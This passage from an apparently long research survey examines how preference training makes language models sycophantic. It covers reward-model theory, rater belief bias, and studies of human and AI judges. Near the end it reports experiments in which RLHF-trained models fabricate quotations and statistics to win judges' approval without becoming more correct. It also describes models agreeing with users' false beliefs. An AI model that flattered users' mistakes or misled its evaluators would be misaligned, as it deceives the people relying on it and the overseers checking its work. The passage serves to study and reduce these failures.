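This result is reassuring only for weak optimisation, because a negative $B$ does not guarantee that a strongly optimised model will become less sycophantic. With the same scores and a base rate of 40%, the exact formula gives about 47% agreement at $\beta = 1$. At that point, training has almost eliminated the fawning answers, but the competent agreeing answers, which raters mildly prefer to corrections, have become more common.

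Actual preferences may also fail to fit any set of scores. Bradley-Terry requires log-odds to add up, so that one answer's lead over a second, plus the second's lead over a third, equals the first's lead over the third. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers whose comparisons break this rule. In this example, $B$ is about 0.32, in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting reward scores the agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. They also prove that a large enough $B$ guarantees a higher average reward for agreeing answers despite such misfit. For instance, if all the mixed-pair probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted reward model misses them by three percentage points on average, any $B$ above 0.33 is enough. That threshold corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing answer about 58% of the time on every mixed pair.

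### Supporting the user and agreeing with oneself

$B$ measures how strongly raters lean toward agreement, but it doesn't distinguish a wish to support the user from self-agreement by raters who share the user's mistake. The motives have different effects when prompts take opposite sides. Suppose one official writes that commuters own most of the cars, and another writes that locals do. A rater who wants to support users adds 0.2 to the log-odds of whichever answer agrees with the prompt. If the rater also believes that commuters own most of the cars, and this belief adds 0.5 to the log-odds of any answer that says so, the tilt toward agreement is 0.7 for the first official and −0.3 for the second. Support for users produces a model that agrees with both officials, while self-agreement, when many raters hold the same belief, produces a model that tells both officials that commuters own most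 of the cars.

Shapira and colleagues interpret $B$ as a preference for whatever stance the prompt signals, not for one side of a debate, and point out that it can be positive for prompts on opposite sides. Support for users fits this description, but self-agreement fits it only if raters tend to share the beliefs of the particular users whose prompts they judge. The surest way to ensure this is to have people rate answers to their own prompts, which Shapira and colleagues call author-coupled labelling. They therefore conjecture that such labelling makes rewards and models more sycophantic.

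The reasoning depends on how common the mistaken belief is. Suppose raters who hold it prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 27% of the time. Sincere prompt writers all hold the belief, so they choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. If only a fifth of independent raters hold it, independent raters as a group choose the agreeing answer 36% of the time, and separating the roles removes the bias. If nine in ten hold it, the rate is 68%, and separating the roles barely reduces the bias. The conjecture is most plausible for idiosyncratic mistakes and weakest for popular ones, such as a city's settled opinion about commuters.

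Adding more raters doesn't correct a mistake that many of them share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as an untested hypothesis, that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward. Shifts in different directions average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if the raters judge independently. The same arithmetic applies to beliefs. If unbiased raters would split evenly on a pair and a shared belief moves the split to 58%, then 100 raters estimate 58% to within about five points and 10,000 estimate it to within about half a point. More raters make the estimate more precise but don't move it toward 50%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that quality checks based on agreement between raters won't remove a bias the raters share.

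Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture directly. To do so, researchers would ask both the people who wrote a set of prompts and a separate group to compare the same answers, then fit a reward model to each group's choices.

The nearest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, who measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The margin was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers in an open system, and 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests. It was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by paid annotators in five countries. These results fit the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their subjects, instructions and answers, and the margins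 include cases where the user was right. Community Alignment is also only partly an example of independent rating, because its annotators first judged answers to prompts supplied to them, then wrote their own prompts and judged the answers to those, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset.

That procedure could provide a better test because the same people did both kinds of rating. A researcher could compare each person's preference for agreement in the two parts, adjusting for the different topics and the fixed order. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

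*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also provides some indirect evidence against a strong effect. In its experiment, 1,500 participants faced 30 kinds of decision, some with AI advice, and did not prefer greater sycophancy. These people were in the author's position, since the advice concerned their own choices. But someone choosing how to act may value a challenge more than someone quickly comparing two answers, and the experiment did not train a reward model on anyone's preferences.

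### Measuring the tilt in real reward models

The theorems assume unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and training that reaches the optimum. In practice, reward models learn from finite samples, and training stops short of the optimum or exploits errors in the reward. Whether public reward models favor agreement is therefore an empirical question, which Shapira and colleagues investigated in two experiments.

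The researchers took factual questions from existing test sets, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat when people stop exercising. In others, the model had already answered, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that supported the user's stance and 64 that put accuracy first. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

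Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, slightly more often on "are you sure" prompts than on prompts with a suggested answer. Corrective answers scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

It is less certain how much of the tilt comes from agreement itself. The instructions for agreeing answers forbade any acknowledgement that the user might be wrong, which probably made those answers sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored this style higher, and they did not control for length or sentiment intensity. Some prompts are also odd tests of error. In one example in the paper, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to see what false belief an answer could correct.

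The three reward models had similar rates of tilt despite their different sizes, but *One Bias After Another* (2026) found wide variation on a related measure. It measured how often reward models that had identified the right answer to a question switched to a user's wrong suggestion. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the rate ranged from 22% to 55% across five reward models, and on the PlausibleQA question set it ranged from 12% to 58%. The first study compares average scores for whole groups of answers, while the second counts reversals. Still, differences this large make it risky to generalise from three reward models to the ones companies use internally.

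The second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts by the sign of their measured tilt, then ran best-of-N with a different language model, which answered without instructions to agree or correct. As N increased, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others. This was partly expected, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the experiment also showed that a tilt measured on answers one model was instructed to write carried over to the ordinary answers of another.

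They also found that a fine-tuned model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This result comes from one pair of models, but it is in the direction the theory predicts for a tilted reward. It is also compatible with the finding by Yang, Zehr and colleagues that most measured sycophancy was present before preference training. The covariance formula describes the change from the base model, so it doesn't explain why the base model in the example already agreed 40% of the time.

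### The agreement penalty

If the tilt comes from the raters, the obvious remedy is to collect better comparisons, which may be infeasible. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that a developer can apply to an existing reward. They require that training should leave the model no more likely to agree with a false belief than the base model was. Among all the distributions that satisfy this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. There is exactly one, and the developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing answer to the prompt:

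$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

$m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average for the corrections. In the running example, these are $e^2$ and $e^1$. Their ratio is $e$, whose logarithm is 1, so with $\beta = 2$ the penalty is 0.5. An agreeing answer now scores $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the same as a correction. Both kinds therefore get the same weight, and agreement returns to 40%.

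The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so it doesn't change how training ranks answers within the agreeing group or within the correcting group. Training can still improve clarity and tone in both. If the reward already favours correction, the formula gives a penalty of zero. But the penalty only prevents agreement with false claims from increasing, so a base model that goes along with 40% of them will still do so after training.

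Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement unchanged. The rates on individual prompts can still change considerably. For example, suppose two prompts have a base rate of 40% and $\beta = 2$, but the first has a gap of 1.0 in favour of agreement and the second has no gap. A shared penalty of about 0.55 restores the average to 40%, but leaves agreement at 62% on the first prompt and 18% on the second.

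Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. *One Bias After Another* gives a reason for caution about interventions of this kind. Users are often right, and a crude correction can discard their correct suggestions along with their mistakes. The paper identified and removed an internal direction in each reward model that separated agreement with a user's suggestion from disagreement. On a set of mathematics questions, one model's rate of switching to a wrong suggestion fell from 87% to 79%, but its rate of benefiting from a correct suggestion, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 61% to 25%. Another model's rate of switching to wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

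The penalty in the paper avoids this in principle because it applies only to prompts whose stance is false. Applying it requires knowing which stances are false and detecting when an answer agrees with them. A prompt may only imply its stance, and an answer can endorse that stance through selective framing without stating it, so soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality. Any workable detector will make mistakes, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them.

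Draft A from the original congestion example would receive no penalty even with a perfect detector, because the official had said nothing about who drives the cars and so the prompt contained no stance for an answer to agree with. To penalise unsupported claims about commuters, the developer would need a detector for that premise and an independent way to establish that it was false. If the developer asked the same raters to settle the facts, their belief about commuters would determine which drafts were penalised.

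## Preference data: what human and AI raters choose

The formal models show how a bias among raters would affect a language model, but not whether raters have that bias. Psychologists looked for it long before anyone trained a model on comparisons, and their experiments are the main reason to expect it in preference data.

### Belief and the judgment of arguments

Suppose someone argues that commuters cause the traffic jams because everyone who causes the jams drives into the centre at eight in the morning, and so do commuters. The conclusion doesn't follow. The mistake is easy to spot if we replace "commuters" with "bakers", because hardly anyone already blames bakers for the jams.

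Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, ran three experiments on this kind of mistake. Participants judged whether conclusions followed from their premises, and some conclusions were much easier to believe than others. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), a short popular account of the work, gives the share of people who accepted each kind of conclusion:

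| Conclusion | Follows from the premises | Doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable | 46% | 8% |

In these figures, validity made a difference of 38 points when people didn't find the conclusion believable, but no difference when they did. Evans and colleagues found the same general pattern throughout, with belief distorting judgments of invalid arguments more than valid ones. Overall, logic had as large an effect as belief, so the participants weren't simply ignoring the task.

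Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, describe two main explanations for belief bias. People may look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find it unbelievable, or they may misunderstand what logical necessity means. If the first explanation is right, a rater who already believed Draft A's conclusion would never examine its step from "most of the cars belong to commuters" to "locals will pay little".

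Belief bias doesn't quite predict that the rater will choose Draft A, though, because the experiments varied whether people believed the conclusion, and the official's two drafts argue for the same one. The bias could affect the choice through an intermediate step, but a preference for familiar premises is somewhat different from belief bias.

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) offer a closer parallel in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They showed 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. One study seemed to confirm the student's existing view and the other seemed to contradict it. As the researchers had predicted, both groups rated the results and procedures that supported their own view as more convincing.

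The experiment is better known for a further claim, that mixed evidence makes opposing sides disagree more, but this has held up less well. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that people sometimes move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often. The bias in ratings seems more robust. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's assessments of essays on two controversial issues were substantially biased in this way. Only the ratings matter for preference data, since a rater can prefer the draft they agree with without becoming more extreme.

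Raters can introduce errors even when they reason well. In the worked example with two premises, shopkeepers who trusted A's premises had good grounds, given their beliefs, to find A the stronger argument. Anyone who is fairly sure of something should look harder at a study that contradicts it. But if a rater's belief is wrong, their mark on Draft A carries the error into the training data.

### Agreement with the user in human comparisons

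The best-known early study of sycophancy in preference data is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They labelled features of the answers in about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and used a Bayesian regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the features that predicted it. Cheng and colleagues later found more flattery and validation in preferred answers than in rejected ones in four datasets, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the differences were small.

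An answer that matches a user's beliefs may be correct, so neither result shows that raters reward mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues addressed this with an AI grader that first labels each of the user's claims as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. The grader then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It marks an answer as inappropriate agreement if the answer fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction.

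The margins for HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment come from this grader's scores for nearly 64,000 pairs of answers:

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin (more minus less) | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 39.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 51.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 69.8% |

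Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Among the remaining comparisons, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The slightly larger margin in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena is therefore due to fewer ties rather than a stronger preference for agreeable answers.

The margins varied a great deal with the kind of claim the user had made:

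| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the margin is small for invalid moral claims, such as when a user wants approval for treating somebody badly. It fits Chatbot Arena less well, because there these claims have the largest margin of the claim types the paper highlights.

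They also compared answers by the yes-or-no mark for inappropriate agreement, and the margins shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These margins are small partly because the two answers seldom differed on this mark. In HH-RLHF, only about 15% of pairs had inappropriate agreement in one answer but not the other, and raters chose the answer with it in about 58% of those pairs. The equivalent figure for Chatbot Arena is 55%. These pairs are similar to the mixed pairs that Shapira and colleagues analyse, so a preference that looks negligible across the whole dataset can be appreciable in the pairs that matter for the reward.

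Raters also disliked unwarranted contradiction. In Chatbot Arena, chosen answers were 4.1 points less likely than rejected ones to challenge a user without good reason. This difference was about twice the size of the one for inappropriate agreement. Some of the raters' apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a reasonable dislike of being corrected when they are right.

The Chatbot Arena margin also varied with the user's manner. When the user's claim was valid, the margin was 21.8 points if the user seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 points if the user invited criticism. When the claim was invalid and the user invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. As the potential harm from wrongly agreeing went from low to high, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

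It is unclear why Community Alignment's results differ so much. Language doesn't explain it, because the margin among its English-language comparisons was only 0.7 points. Its annotators weren't uniformly resistant to agreement either. Those in the United States favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user made an invalid factual claim, and the less agreeable one by 14.2 points when the user made a contested claim about themselves, though each figure rests on a few hundred comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the way developers collect comparisons affects the role raters adopt, so that an Arena voter picks a personal favourite while a Community Alignment annotator thinks more about values. Three of these researchers helped create Community Alignment, so they know it from the inside and may have a stake in its reputation.

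All these margins depend on the grader. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers and discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched their majority view on 92% of the answers. In all 24 errors, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority didn't. It also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 examples that it hadn't seen. On the actual preference data, however, AI graders often disagreed with each other. Any two of the three that the researchers tried gave the same label for inappropriate agreement on 71 to 78% of answers, but they matched on which answer was more agreeable (or whether the two tied) for only 54 to 61% of pairs. Random errors would tend to shrink a margin rather than create one, and the margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size, and the figures for particular kinds of claim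 are the least certain.

### The raters' own beliefs

Evidence about what the raters believed is much more indirect. Sharma and colleagues, like Bhattacharjee and colleagues, compared each answer with the view in the user's message. In Chatbot Arena the voter wrote that message, so the margin of 23.4 points on invalid moral claims could come from a wish for support, a preference for answers that match the voter's own views, or both. In HH-RLHF, a crowdworker playing the user might conscientiously pick an agreeable answer while privately thinking that user wrong.

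Information about raters doesn't solve the problem if they are judging answers to their own prompts. The PRISM dataset links ratings to a survey of the raters, but the raters also wrote the prompts. Community Alignment is more useful here because its annotators first judged answers to prompts they were given. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues grouped those annotators only by language and country, not by their views on the topic.

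Earlier research on persuasion had a similar problem. Studies of public debate forums had attributed changes of mind to the debaters' language and how they interacted. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, Durmus and Cardie (2019) examined readers' prior beliefs, which psychologists already regarded as an influence. A reader may find one debater eloquent because they already agreed with that debater.

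Recording people's prior beliefs is practical. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and climate change, then asked them to judge disputed factual claims with help from AI. Some read a debate between two AI advisers, while others heard from a single adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. People who read the debate judged the claims more accurately. However, the study measured accuracy, not which argument people preferred, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence about preferences.

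To test this directly, researchers could ask raters who they think causes the traffic jams, and only later show them Drafts A and B. If 70% of the raters who blame commuters chose A, compared with 40% of the others, the 30-point difference would measure how much the belief affects the choice, provided the two groups were otherwise alike. If both groups chose A 55% of the time, something else about the draft would explain its success. With groups of equal size, 55% of all raters would choose A in either case.

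### AI raters with written criteria

An AI rater usually works from instructions, which can favour agreement even when nobody intended them to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in their second study with 20 values that seemed likely to make a rater favour agreement, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They picked these from a catalogue of 3,602 values and groups of values found in conversations between people and AI. They then had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy in the instructions.

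Some of the criteria required agreement anyway. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers wrote a comparison criterion that favoured its opposite. They trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on scores from an AI rater using one criterion or the other. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely.

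After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, on average, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on its opposite. A model trained with neutral criteria did so in 37.9%. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is modest, but it had the same sign for all 20 values and was still growing, up from 1.07 points at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, at 5.98 points.

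The experiment shows that a plausible-sounding instruction to be supportive can end up rewarding agreement with mistaken users. This can happen without any influence from the AI rater's own opinions, because the written criterion specifies whose view to favour. The researchers chose values they expected to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show how often developers write such criteria by accident. With 20 randomly chosen values, some gaps favoured agreement and others went the other way. The experiment also used only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

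A third study used no raters. The researchers gave 14 finished models a short profile of the user just before a message designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of some other person had little effect. The rise was only 2.42 points when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message. The profiles described invented people whose preferences were unusually clear, so the researchers expect smaller effects in ordinary use.

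Only the profile changed in that study, so the extra agreement came from the model responding to the user as it answered. An opinion learned from raters would appear with or without a profile, so the experiment provides little evidence about self-agreement, even though its effect was the largest of the three.

### AI raters and their own beliefs

Developers can ask an AI rater for its opinions as often as they like, which would be difficult with thousands of human raters. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether AI judges can set aside their own beliefs when rating arguments. They built a dataset of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful generalisations about groups. They asked 15 models to rate how persuasive the arguments were from 1 to 7.

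The simplest test uses a bare assertion, a single sentence that gives no reasons. One model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7. It rated the same sentence with "cannot" 6, with a comment praising its reliance on evidence, although the sentence contains none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. Among the models Zahraei and colleagues list, the average gap between the acceptable and the harmful version ranged from 0.78 points for a small Qwen3 model to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse. It reached 3.4 points in the worst conditions. A bare assertion that matched a model's position could score 6 or 7, while a well-made argument for the opposite scored 1 or 2.

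The models did this even when told to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed. None of the four versions of the instructions removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. The researchers also read the explanations that models gave for high scores on bare assertions. In 88% of these cases, the model acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence but rated it highly anyway, typically because it was true. In another 11%, the model appealed to a vague scientific consensus, and in 1% it cited evidence that the argument didn't contain. Since the models usually noticed the missing evidence, telling them to look more carefully might not help.

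One objection is that the models may treat "persuasive" as "likely to persuade sensible people", who are readier to accept that bleach does not cure COVID-19. The ratings would then follow the truth, or at least a reasonable forecast of what people will accept. To address this, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, so there were no facts about him for the ratings to follow. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 documents that criticised him, then asked each copy to rate arguments about him.

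After training on praise of Anvik, the model raised its score for the unsupported claim that he is smart from 1 to 6 and cut its score for a strong argument against him from 7 to 1. Another copy, trained on criticism of him, raised its score for the claim that he is a criminal from 1 to 7. These shifts were larger than the averages, which were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points, and the training was intensive, with up to 500 passes over the documents. But Anvik is fictional, so the difference can't come from facts about his real character. The beliefs the model learned about him changed how persuasive it rated arguments about him.

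This is the most direct evidence of self-agreement available for preference training, from either human or AI raters, but it has two limits in the congestion case. Most of the arguments concern claims on which a well-trained model is right to take a side, so they do not show how models handle disputed local facts. The bare assertions also differ in their conclusions, while Drafts A and B differ in their premises.

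Zahraei and colleagues also tested essay grading, debate judging and fact-checking. When two debaters gave speeches with the same structure, all five models they list favoured the debater defending the true side, by 0.36 to 2.22 points on harmful claims. Asking for explicit reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions, and OLMo 3's gap in debate judging grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. In fact-checking, Gemma 2 9B followed its own belief over a supplied document in 90% of misinformation cases. This is harder to interpret as a fault, because a user might well want a model to reject a document that says bleach cures COVID-19.

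A gap in scores may not always reflect a model's beliefs. The researchers compared 2,947 pairs of sentences that differed only in which social group they mentioned. Gemma 2 gave 7 out of 7 to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and 1 out of 7 to the same sentence about white people, on the grounds that it perpetuated racism. The low score probably came from the sentence's resemblance to racist statements the model had learned to refuse, rather than from a belief that white people shouldn't own property. Zahraei and colleagues found that one safety dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 42 claims of white superiority for a model to refuse and none of Black superiority.

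### What direct preference optimisation adds

The openly documented Tülu 3 model allowed Zahraei and colleagues to measure the gap after each stage of training. These figures are for the first of their four sets of instructions:

| After this stage | Gap on harmful claims | Gap on misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 2.44 | 3.29 |
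| Checkable rewards | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Preference training widened the gap by 0.4 to 1.0 points under all four sets of instructions, and the final stage changed it little. Roughly three-quarters of the misinformation gap was already present before DPO began, although Zahraei and colleagues call DPO the critical amplification stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a similar pattern for sycophancy toward users.

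The researchers suspect the training data more than DPO, because the gap persisted through three stages with different objectives. The comparison can't settle this, since Tülu 3's developers changed the data and the method together at each stage. To separate their effects, researchers would have to run DPO on pairs that don't favour either side of these claims. The rise also doesn't show that raters favoured their own opinions. Comparisons in which a rater's chosen answer correctly rejected misinformation could strengthen the model's belief, which could then affect its judgment of arguments.

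A trained model can also serve as a rater, as GPT-4.1 did for OLMo 3. If an AI rater marks down good arguments for conclusions it rejects, the next model trained on its comparisons can learn to do the same.

### How AI and human judgments of persuasion differ

An AI rater with its own beliefs could still choose the arguments people find persuasive if people shared those beliefs. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged whether each reply would have changed the poster's mind.

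The models were right 54 to 59% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance with equal numbers of successes and failures. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Some models were too hard to persuade, such as GLM-4.7, which missed many successful replies. Others were too easy to persuade, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which accepted many replies that had failed. Still, the models agreed with one another much more than with the people.

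Each label records how one person reacted, and other people might also struggle to predict that reaction, so a low kappa alone needn't mean that AI and human judgment differ in kind. The features of successful replies are better evidence. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But people were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced words that weren't in their original post, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to it. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to the writer's credibility. Chen and colleagues also describe models as more responsive to formatting, but the estimated effects for people and models are almost identical.

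The difference over new content is relevant to arguments from accepted premises, because a reply that repeats the poster's own terms stays close to what the poster already accepts. The models overrated such replies compared with the posters themselves. This result is only suggestive, since similar vocabulary is only a rough sign of shared premises. If it holds more widely, an AI rater could favour Draft A partly because it sounds like the shopkeepers, and misjudge how they would react.

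AI raters look much better in *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 models scored 631 debate speeches. Fifteen people had already rated each speech on how well it opened the case for its side. Several models agreed with individual human raters as closely as those raters agreed with each other. The larger models also tended to rank the speeches in much the same order as the average human ratings did.

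The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Averaging the ratings of 15 people evens out their individual convictions, whereas a ChangeMyView poster is one person with a definite opinion. An AI rater may therefore approximate a crowd's idea of a good speech but be bad at predicting what will persuade a particular opponent. The shopkeepers in the congestion case are more like the poster because they start with doubts about the charge.

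Even in the debate study, strong models gave lower scores than people did, and the gap varied between speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4 out of 5, close to the human ratings, but gave speeches by the old GPT-2 model about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. Lowering every score equally wouldn't affect a Bradley-Terry reward model, but an AI rater with this uneven pattern would reward polished writing more heavily than human raters would.

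AI raters can also be too easy to convince. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to check answers to questions about images. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers. When the same answers came with a plausible justification, they rejected only 29.7%. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain justifications.

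The explanations also led the models to accept more correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues conclude that explanations lowered the models' standard for acceptance without clearly changing their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found a similar divide. Weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning behind them, while stronger judges were more selective and sometimes used the reasoning to judge more accurately.

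This seems to conflict with the evidence from Zahraei and colleagues, whose AI judges refused to credit good arguments for conclusions they rejected. The results may differ because models hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Training gives models a settled view on bleach and COVID-19, but probably not on the contents of a particular chart, and the judges of the image questions could answer only about half of them on their own, on average. That can't be the whole explanation, because persuasive arguments also misled those judges on easy questions. The question of who drives into one city's centre is more like the chart question, so an AI rater might have no belief about the answer and accept whichever draft sounded more plausible.

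The apparent source of a claim can also change an AI rater's verdict. *DialDefer* (2026) found that presenting material as a conversation shifted the verdicts of five models by 15.9 points on average but changed their accuracy by less than two points. Whether a claim appeared to come from a person or another AI caused the largest shifts. The same model could become more deferential on one subject and more sceptical on another, with deference more common on social questions and scepticism on graduate-level science.

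## Training experiments: models compared before and after preference training

A bias in raters' choices matters only if training passes it on to the model. The most direct way to find out is to test the same model before and after training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with human judges, and tests whether training for approval makes a model right more often or only makes it look right more often.

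### Approval and correctness

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers they could check. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had received the most votes from earlier readers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python solution, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests for that problem.

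The researchers used RLHF to train small models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading passages and the other on votes in Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This was meant to imitate how people check code, since people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The substitute reward matched people's verdicts almost as closely (a correlation of 0.59) as those verdicts matched each other (0.63).

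Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
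|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three runs while correctness barely changed. In one reading run, the judges' final answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

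The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the judges in the three runs, so a few gullible judges don't explain it either.

Time pressure probably matters more. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, and in three minutes someone reading 250 words a minute would get through roughly a fifth of a passage. Many raters are equally rushed, so the condition is realistic, but Wen and colleagues didn't vary the three-minute limit to measure its effect.

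### How the misleading arguments worked

One reading question was about what would follow from redirecting funds toward open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. It supported this with apparent quotations from the passage that named economists and gave savings in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The judge agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason. Even if the figures had been genuine, they wouldn't have shown that publishers gain, because they described gains to national economies.

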